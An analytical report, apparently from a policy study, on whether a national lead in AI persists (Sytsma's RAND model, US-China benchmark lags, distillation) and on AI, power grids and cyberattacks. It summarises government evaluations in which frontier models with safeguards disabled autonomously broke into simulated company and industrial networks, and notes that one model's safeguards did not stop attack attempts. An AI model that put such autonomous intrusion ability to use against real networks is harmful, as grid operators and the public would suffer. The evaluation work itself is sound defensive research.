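Court rulings and election results also depend on people to carry them out. Judges have no troops, and a president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials stop taking the president's orders. The government still ran on human staff during the disputes of 2026, so those disputes provide little evidence about whether a court could stop a leader whose soldiers and officials were loyal machines.

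## Does a lead in AI last?

People who fear permanent dominance think a lead in AI can keep growing, while sceptics think rivals will narrow it. A lead could also stay about the same for years. That would keep dependent states dependent, but it would not by itself put one country in charge of the world.

The economist Tobias Sytsma built the RAND model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* to work out which conditions make a lead grow or shrink. Nobody can yet measure most of those conditions directly, but tests of American and Chinese models show how long the lead has been so far.

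### How one gap widens another

Sytsma's model tracks four gaps between a leading country or bloc and a follower. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap is how much more its economy uses AI. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips and data centres that run AI, and the capital gap is the difference in everything else businesses invest in, such as factories.

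The technology gap and the deployment gap widen each other. More companies use AI as it gets better, and their use produces data and experience that help developers improve it. Both gaps also raise the leader's income, which pays for more factories and data centres. The data centres matter because companies need chips to run AI.

Other forces close the gaps. Engineers copy the leader's methods, slower companies eventually adopt AI, and the follower builds data centres of its own. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as chips are plentiful, two equations describe the balance:

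yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The numbers λx and λz are negative if the gaps tend to close by themselves. β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. The model measures gaps in logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two sides are equal, and doubling a gap turns a twofold advantage into a fourfold one.

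A lead dies away only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

The first requires that the gaps, taken together, tend to close. The second requires that this tendency be stronger than the loop in which the gaps in technology and deployment widen each other.

Sytsma illustrates this with invented cases. In the "scaling wall", advantages fade quickly and wider use of AI does little to improve the technology. In the "development flywheel", advantages fade almost as quickly, but use and improvement strongly reinforce each other.

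| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Closing of each gap by itself (λ) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| Effect of deployment on technology (β) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Effect of technology on deployment (ρ) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Strength of hardware limits (τ) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Effect of income on hardware (μ) | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Suppose both gaps start at 0.5. In the scaling-wall case, copying shrinks the technology gap at a rate of 0.125 a year and deployment adds only 0.025, so the follower catches up. In the flywheel case, copying subtracts 0.1 a year and deployment adds 0.45, so the lead grows even though the follower is copying and AI does not speed up AI research.

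A real flywheel would soon run short of chips. The leader's progress would then depend on a slower loop, in which income buys chips, chips allow more deployment, and deployment improves the AI. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. With the flywheel's numbers, and investment that adjusts quickly, the gaps eventually grow at about 70 per cent a year while chips are plentiful and about 15 per cent once they are scarce.

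### What the simulations can tell us

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. He ran each of the eight combinations 500 times, with each run covering 20 years. The table shows the share of runs in which the leader reached 100 times the follower's income.

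| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The gap closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs in each combination, so a longer head start hardly changed whether the lead grew, although it made extreme dominance more common. In the remaining runs the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader had, on average, only about 1.3 times the follower's income.

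These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma let it vary from −0.30 to 0.50, where a positive value means that better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research by more than copying can offset. Five eighths of that range is above zero. Because λz is always negative in the simulations, any positive λx breaks the second condition, so most runs were certain to diverge.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or roughly 78 per cent, ended with the hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, which is about 5 per cent. Two of those 82 came from the flywheel alone and the rest from the hardware loop. These results give good reason to expect lasting dominance if AI improves itself in this way, and much less reason otherwise. The model can't show how likely such self-improvement is.

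The top of the range is partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for a country's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He had no data for β and ρ, so he let both vary from 0 to 1.

He also tested what the follower could do once the leader had five times its income. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. In its strongest form it prevented most hundredfold gaps that came from accumulated wealth, but few that came from self-improving AI. A medium version prevented 67.5 per cent of the first kind and 6.2 per cent of the second. "Ecosystem containment", which keeps the leader's products out of other countries' markets, prevented only 19.3 and 0.8 per cent respectively,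 even at full strength.

Followers did better when they acted earlier. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the gaps caused by self-improving AI if the follower began while the income gap was still small. But full-stack denial looks a lot like American export controls, which are a policy used by a leader. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could use full-stack denial only if it controlled a chokepoint of its own, as China does with rare earths.

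The model also assumes that AI can do any job a person can, works reliably and stays under its owner's control. It keeps the strength of every feedback constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as the gap grew, some of the runaway leads would level off at a very large size.

### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could hack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is probably the most careful comparison of a leading Chinese model with its American competitors on a skill that matters for security.

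In the test on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the best closed models gained full control in about half of cases and Kimi K3 in none. Models also earned partial credit for earlier stages of an attack, such as crashing the program. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24 per cent.

The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders, so these results apply only to small, poorly protected companies.

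The American models ran without their usual safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For a criminal with no special access, the practical difference between the models may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

The missing browser attacks could be due to timing just as easily as to a limit on what Chinese developers can do. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper by AISI, two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. Kimi K3 came out only three months later, so a developer that was steadily six months behind would not have matched them yet.

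### How long the American lead is

Epoch AI combines many tests into a capability index. By that measure, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports similar results from American government tests. In April CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It then tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, and found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

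Other observers think the gap between the top American and Chinese models has nearly vanished. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October.

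The percentage-point gap between two models' scores can be small simply because a test is too easy. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 99.5. On another set, GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead. On CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1. An average across such tests depends mostly on which ones the analyst includes.

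Another advantage of private tests is that developers can't have trained their models on the answers. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on CAISI's private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Counting from release dates can mislead too. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute took this as evidence that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out that Opus 4.8 was 49 days old at the time and Fable 5 was 37. Taken literally, those ages imply a lag of five to seven weeks, but the blogger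 doubts that the benchmarks justify this reading.

Measuring the lead by release dates also leaves out models that developers keep from the public. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, scored 57 per cent on the browser flaws, while GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 41 per cent. Comparing only products on sale would have missed that part of the American lead.

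Most of the stricter tests up to the summer of 2026 therefore suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months, depending on the skill. That is close to the average since 2023, so the tests give little support to the idea that the lead is growing rapidly or about to disappear. The latest estimate is less favourable to China, with Ahmed (2026) putting the possible lag at up to nine months in late November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

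### How far open models trail

For a country that wants a model nobody can switch off, the lag that matters is how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. AISI found that this lag in hacking skills was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January, up slightly from three in a study the previous October.

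AISI looked only at hacking and Epoch AI at general capability, so both could be right. Epoch AI's index alone supports more than one estimate of how long a lead lasts. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months.

Open models are often much cheaper, which matters to a ministry with a limited budget. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but a buyer could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

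### Chips, money and researchers

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

The hardware gap seems to be widening. An estimate that Anthropic cited has Huawei's output falling from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. By that estimate, Huawei's output will grow only if Nvidia's more than doubles. Huawei's site at Horinger more than quadrupled its capacity in eight months of 2026, but Epoch AI expects it to grow much more slowly over the following year.

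Investment is similarly unequal. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. That comparison excludes spending by the Chinese state, estimated at $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier grows two to three and a half times each year, so a follower with a fixed budget would soon be unable to keep up.

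These are the parts of Sytsma's hardware loop, but nobody has shown that the loop is running. It requires AI to earn enough to pay for the next round of construction, but American companies are paying for many of their data centres with investors' money and debt.

China is stronger in AI talent. CFR reports that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. China's researchers are also spread across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. If one Chinese company falls behind, another may keep up.

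### Distillation

Some of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer pays only for those answers, not for the thousands of failed experiments the leader may have funded to learn how to produce good ones. In Sytsma's model, distillation makes λx more negative because it helps the follower close the technology gap.

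Distillation is limited because a model that learns only from another model's answers can learn only what those answers contain, and is unlikely to become much better than the model it learns from. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at writing attacks than at other tasks. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models refuse many such requests and so provide few examples to copy. However, the three months between the April models and Kimi K3 would also explain it.

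By July 2026 the Trump administration was accusing Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property and was threatening to respond, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

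Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. In the same article, an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

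If the American official is right, the Chinese lag should grow noticeably once American companies block distillation, but if distillation is a minor factor, blocking it will change little. Ahmed's article links the possible nine-month lag to both a crackdown on distillation and export controls. With both happening at once, it will be hard to tell which one is responsible.

### Whether Chinese companies are closing their models

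Epoch AI's records give some support to Leicht's suspicion that Chinese companies are giving up on open weights. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but then offered only paid access to the bigger Qwen3-Max in September and to Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026. However, Alibaba was already selling Qwen Plus this way in April 2025, so it may just be continuing to keep some products closed.

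Other companies still publish their models. TechInformed reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and that Moonshot published Kimi K3 under its own licence. Rising training costs give all of them a reason to stop, since anyone can run a published model without paying its developer.

If they did stop, open models would fall further behind even if China kept pace with the United States. Countries without frontier developers could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they would have to rely on a Chinese or American company for anything newer.

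### Signs to watch for

The best evidence would come from giving each new generation of American and Chinese models the same private tests. Measuring the lag in months is not enough, because the same lag means a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores rose by 6 index points a year with older kinds of model and by 14 with the "reasoning" models that followed. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of 3.5 points at the old pace and means a gap of about 8 at the new one.

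Since that change, the frontier has risen in a straight line. If AI were already strongly accelerating its own improvement, the line should bend upwards, unless the tests don't capture the acceleration. The clearest sign that a lead in AI helps to extend itself would be an upward bend in the American line with no similar bend in the Chinese line a few months later. Some of this might be hidden inside companies that use their best models for research before selling them, so it is also worth tracking how long they hold models back.

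If open models stay their usual four to seven months behind, they should match the April 2026 jump in hacking ability between August and November. A delay of a year or more would suggest that the hardest skills are becoming harder to copy. If Chinese developers matched the jump after losing access to American models' answers, that would be strong evidence that they can keep up without distillation.

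Evidence of Sytsma's slower route to dominance would appear in company accounts and data centre construction. If the United States keeps widening its roughly sevenfold advantage over China in AI compute, and American companies pay for new data centres mostly from their AI earnings, the hardware loop is probably operating. If that advantage shrinks, or if companies in many countries earn good profits from cheap models that are six months old, the lead is losing its economic value.

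## Energy: supplying it, running the grid and attacking it

A lead in AI would give a country control over energy only if better models helped it own power stations, run other countries' grids or shut those grids down. AI companies now pay for a lot of new power generation, mostly to supply their own data centres. Grid operators use plenty of AI, but little of it is frontier AI. The best models have improved fastest at breaking into computer networks, but running a grid still takes much more than a successful break-in.

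### AI companies as buyers and owners of power

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency expected their use to more than double by 2030. Demand is very uneven between countries. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, and American technology companies run many of them.

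AI companies secure their electricity in several ways. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which gave the owner a reason to reopen it. In August 2025 the utility Entergy won permission to build three gas plants in Louisiana, totalling nearly 2,300 megawatts, because Meta was building a huge data centre there. In December 2025 Google's parent company agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres together.

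These deals give AI companies electricity, and sometimes a power plant, but no authority over who else gets power. They can, however, raise the price of electricity for other customers. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays power plants to be available when demand is high, at a price set by auction. That price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and PJM's independent market monitor blamed much of the increase on data centres.

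Regulators and lawmakers have put limits on how data centres get and use electricity. In November 2024 US federal regulators rejected a plan to send more electricity from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant directly to an Amazon data centre next door, and Amazon and the plant's owner later agreed to use the public grid instead. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator make large new data centres cut their consumption in an emergency. In December 2025 Ireland's regulator decided that new data centres must provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. Local opposition also blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research group.

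AI companies are in a weak position to threaten to leave their local utility. Cruzes (2026) points out in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that developers can install chips much faster than utilities can build power lines and substations. Training is also hard to move because thousands of chips have to work in sync in one place, so a developer that has filled a building with chips needs the local utility for years.

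Data centres can disturb a grid, even by accident. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia made about 60 of them switch to backup power almost at once, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand. Operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the grid stable. Someone who controlled that many data centres could do this deliberately, but it would not let them run the grid.

A country made rich by AI might try to buy foreign grids. Since 2009, China's State Grid has owned 40 per cent of the company that runs the Philippine transmission network, a stake it acquired without a lead in AI. More money would allow a foreign buyer to make bigger offers, but host governments could still refuse them. In 2018 a German state bank bought a fifth of the grid operator 50Hertz to keep State Grid out.

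### AI in the control room

A grid operator plans the next day by forecasting how much electricity people will use and how much wind and solar power will be available. It then works out the cheapest set of other plants that can cover the difference. AI is well established in this forecasting. In 2019 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that predicted wind farms' output 36 hours ahead, and estimated that this had made their electricity about 20 per cent more valuable. Such systems learn from weather data and past output, and are far smaller than the most advanced chatbots and agents.

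Dispatch, the choice of which power plants to run, relies mostly on conventional optimisation software, much of it from industrial companies such as Siemens, GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy. Newer AI is arriving first in office work. In April 2025, for example, PJM and Google announced a project to speed up applications to connect new power plants. Mistakes in this work waste engineers' time but don't cause blackouts.

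A power grid does not need AI to keep supply and demand equal from second to second. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly, and automatic controls detect the change and increase the generators' output.

An operator that lost its AI forecasts could therefore return to older statistical methods and keep more plants in reserve. If demand were 30,000 megawatts and the typical forecasting error rose from 2 to 3 per cent, the operator would want roughly another 300 megawatts on standby, the output of one medium-sized gas plant. Customers would pay a little more. A European operator also has an alternative supplier in the government-funded European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has run its own AI weather model since February 2025.

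The frontier premium in running a grid thus looks small, but it could grow. Operators have far more to coordinate on a grid with millions of batteries, solar panels and electric cars than on one with a few hundred power stations. Cruzes proposes a design in which AI agents make decisions about data centres, communication networks and energy systems, test them on a simulated copy of those systems, and then carry them out. He also distinguishes legal sovereignty (ownership and jurisdiction) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it). A country that bought such a system from a foreign company might lose operational sovereignty even if it kept legal sovereignty.

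The Baltic states had a version of this problem without AI. Until February 2025, the grids of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were synchronised with those of Russia and Belarus, and a control centre in Moscow managed their common frequency. The three countries spent years building new links and equipment before they could disconnect and join the continental European grid. An AI supplier would have comparable power only if a grid could not stay stable without the supplier's model and replacing that model took about as long.

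Companies that sell connected equipment are closer to that position than AI developers are. Chinese manufacturers make most of the world's solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, and can often update them over the internet. Lithuania passed a law in 2024 to block Chinese remote access to its larger solar, wind and battery sites.

### From an intrusion to a blackout

Engineers designed much of a grid's control equipment to last for decades, and some of it dates from a time when they assumed anyone who could reach a device was allowed to use it. Wind farms and substations often have nobody on site, so their owners manage them remotely.

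An intruder who gets into a power company's office computers still has to reach the control systems, learn what the equipment does, and switch off enough of it at once to cause a serious blackout. Operators keep spare capacity so that the grid can survive the sudden loss of its largest plant or line. If an attack causes a blackout anyway, engineers start restoring power immediately.

The clearest examples of successful cyberattacks on power grids are from Ukraine. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three companies. The outages lasted up to six hours, until crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. A year later another attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. In both cases the attackers could not stop Ukrainian engineers from restoring power.

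An attack on Poland hit many more sites but had less effect. On 29 December 2025, during severe winter weather, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment, and the farms lost contact with the companies that manage the local grids. But Paganini (2026), in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, reports that electricity and heat supplies continued. Polish officials still called the attack "a significant escalation", according to European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks*.

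Investigators took months to establish the full extent of the campaign. In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, disclosed that the attackers had hit a second heat and power plant the previous December, by a route investigators had never seen. Specialists disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence.

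Poland's experience suggests that attackers can gain access to many small sites more easily than they can use them to cause a blackout. It is weaker evidence about grids with little spare capacity, or about attacks that ruin equipment that is hard to replace. When an accidental failure blacked out almost all of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators restored most of the supply within a day because the equipment was largely intact. Large transformers can take years to order and build, so an attack that destroyed several could cause a much longer crisis.

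### How well AI can attack a network

All of these attacks happened before AI hacking ability jumped in April 2026. In March, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, had reported more modest abilities. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the best public models had gone in 18 months from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack, and the models struggled to manage several processes at once. They were also noisy enough to be fairly easy to detect.

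The UK's AISI recorded the first complete success within weeks. It uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. One, The Last Ones, is the 32-step company network on which the Chinese model Kimi K3 later did worse than American models. Another, Cooling Tower, involves the kind of control technology used in power plants and factories, according to The Decoder, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. In December AISI added results from a harder network called Zero Energy.

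| Results published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

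Cooling Tower is the most relevant of these to energy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that when Mythos Preview first failed, it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, not the industrial ones. That failure was therefore no evidence that industrial equipment is especially hard for AI, and the newer version got through both parts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model began with access to it. A real power plant has staff who can notice a problem and switch to manual control.

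AISI also estimates how long a task the best models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. That raised the implied growth over a year from nearly three times to nearly six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, doing so well that AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, could no longer measure their limits.

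Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to solve it, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it.

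AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public cannot simply buy this ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits of the tests. The network was smaller than most company networks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The network also had automatic protections but no security team watching it. The tests therefore cannot show whether the models could stay hidden or cause lasting damage. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a pass shows that a model can do at least this much.

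The cost may matter more than the perfect score. At $168 a run, a government could make 1,000 attempts for $168,000, less than a small team of experts costs in a year. In each attempt on a real grid, attackers would still have to get in and then use that access to cause a blackout. But a shortage of skilled people used to limit how many targets a state could work on at once, and AI is removing that limit.

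Researchers disagree about how much this changes attacks by one state on another. An essay in Lawfare argues that automation matters least when states attack large, well-funded organisations, because these defenders have plenty of data and can also use AI effectively. That argument applies better to a national transmission company than to a small town's electricity supplier. A study by Andrew Lohn for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence, because both sides have many different goals.

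### Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded to the danger from its Mythos Preview model by giving defenders access first. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it did not release it to the public but offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which Epoch AI describes as an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. The named launch partners, which included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, were American, and none was an electricity company. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

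Choosing software makers made sense because one fix to an operating system protects everyone who installs it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Stanciuc, Mythos also found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government test, and American agencies tried it for espionage as well as defence.

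Most foreign defenders had to wait for access, and European Union institutions openly demanded it. In June, an order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. When the US government later began to widen allied access through Glasswing, the first American companies had been using Mythos to look for flaws for almost three months.

Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the immediate problem may be frontier models finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Volunteers who maintain a free program in their evenings can't handle hundreds of reports as fast as a model can write them.

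A published fix also protects only those who install it. Until a grid company installs it, the fix may help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw in the old version.

Sceptics question whether keeping Mythos from the public achieved much. Epoch AI notes that they argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. If the two models are equally capable, the partners' advantage lasted only weeks. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that such models are safe to release, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers need time to adopt new tools.

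### The defenders with the least money and staff

The theory behind Glasswing is that AI can help defenders more than attackers if they invest enough. Murphy and Stone (2025) explain this in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, using earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Any fixed piece of software has a limited number of flaws. If both sides search only a little, an attacker will probably find one the defender has missed, but if both search thoroughly, the defender may find and fix them all.

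Murphy and Stone object that most organisations don't invest like this. They call those that have old software, few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge organizations". A British government survey they cite found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

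Many such organisations have been safe because nobody bothered to attack them. Suppose a criminal has a one in ten chance of extorting £2,000 from a small company, so an attempt is worth £200 on average. If the attempt takes £3,000 of a skilled hacker's time, it isn't worth making. If AI can make the attempt for £65, the criminal can expect to profit from attacking the company and thousands like it, even though their security hasn't changed.

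Murphy and Stone expect AI to give attackers working exploits sooner as well, so these organisations would have to repair flaws faster than today's best defenders do. They may invest only after suffering serious damage, as companies usually do.

Electricity supply has many organisations like this. The United States alone has about 900 rural electric cooperatives and some 2,000 publicly owned utilities, many of them small. A cooperative with one computer specialist would gain little from a model that produced 200 warnings, because someone would still have to check each one and plan the repairs. It needs tested fixes and people to install them. Access to the most advanced models is more useful to the companies that supply the cooperative's equipment and software.

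Woodward and Rogoyski apply the argument to countries. A state is in the same position as the cooperative if its enemies attack with frontier models and its own defenders can't get them because of price, poor infrastructure or a foreign government's decision. Its problem is harder to solve, because a small American utility can at least ask its own government for help.

### Whether basic security is enough

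The usual reply is that most victims don't need a frontier model to defend themselves, because they haven't yet taken ordinary precautions. In April 2026 the British government told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against any others, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise calls effective security controls the best defence.

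Evidence from real attacks supports this advice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, often using cheap open models. Yet the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Earlier that month, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had blamed the growing danger on flaws that organisations had tolerated for far too long.

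It is less clear whether the total number of attacks has risen. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Both findings could be true if existing attackers are switching to AI.

But basic security is harder to maintain when attackers move faster. A company that takes two weeks to install an update may have been safe when criminals needed a month to exploit the flaw. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expects automated defence to struggle to keep pace. Criminals lose nothing if their AI agent shuts down a target by mistake, but a substation's owner is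 accountable for the blackout if a defensive agent wrongly shuts the substation down.

Zero Energy is the most serious challenge to the reply. The simulated company followed many recommended practices, and two models still broke in every time. The test shows that careful design alone may not stop the best models, but because of the setup error and the missing security team, it doesn't establish that good basic security has failed. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A month earlier, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

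Basic precautions therefore still offer the most protection for the money, especially against the cheap models that most criminals use. A national grid company targeted by a foreign government also needs people watching its network around the clock, spare equipment, and staff who have practised running the grid by hand.

### What control of a grid would look like

To show that it controls a grid, an attacker would have to keep the power on for some customers and off for others, for as long as it chose, while local engineers tried to stop it. Causing a blackout shows only that the grid is vulnerable. None of the attacks in Ukraine or Poland came close to showing control. An attacker would have to overcome local staff as well as software, because staff can disconnect a compromised computer and operate switches by hand.

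Even an army that captures a power station may not be able to make much use of it. Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. They held the site and much of its workforce, but by September all six reactors had stopped supplying power, so Russia had denied Ukraine the electricity without gaining much use of it.

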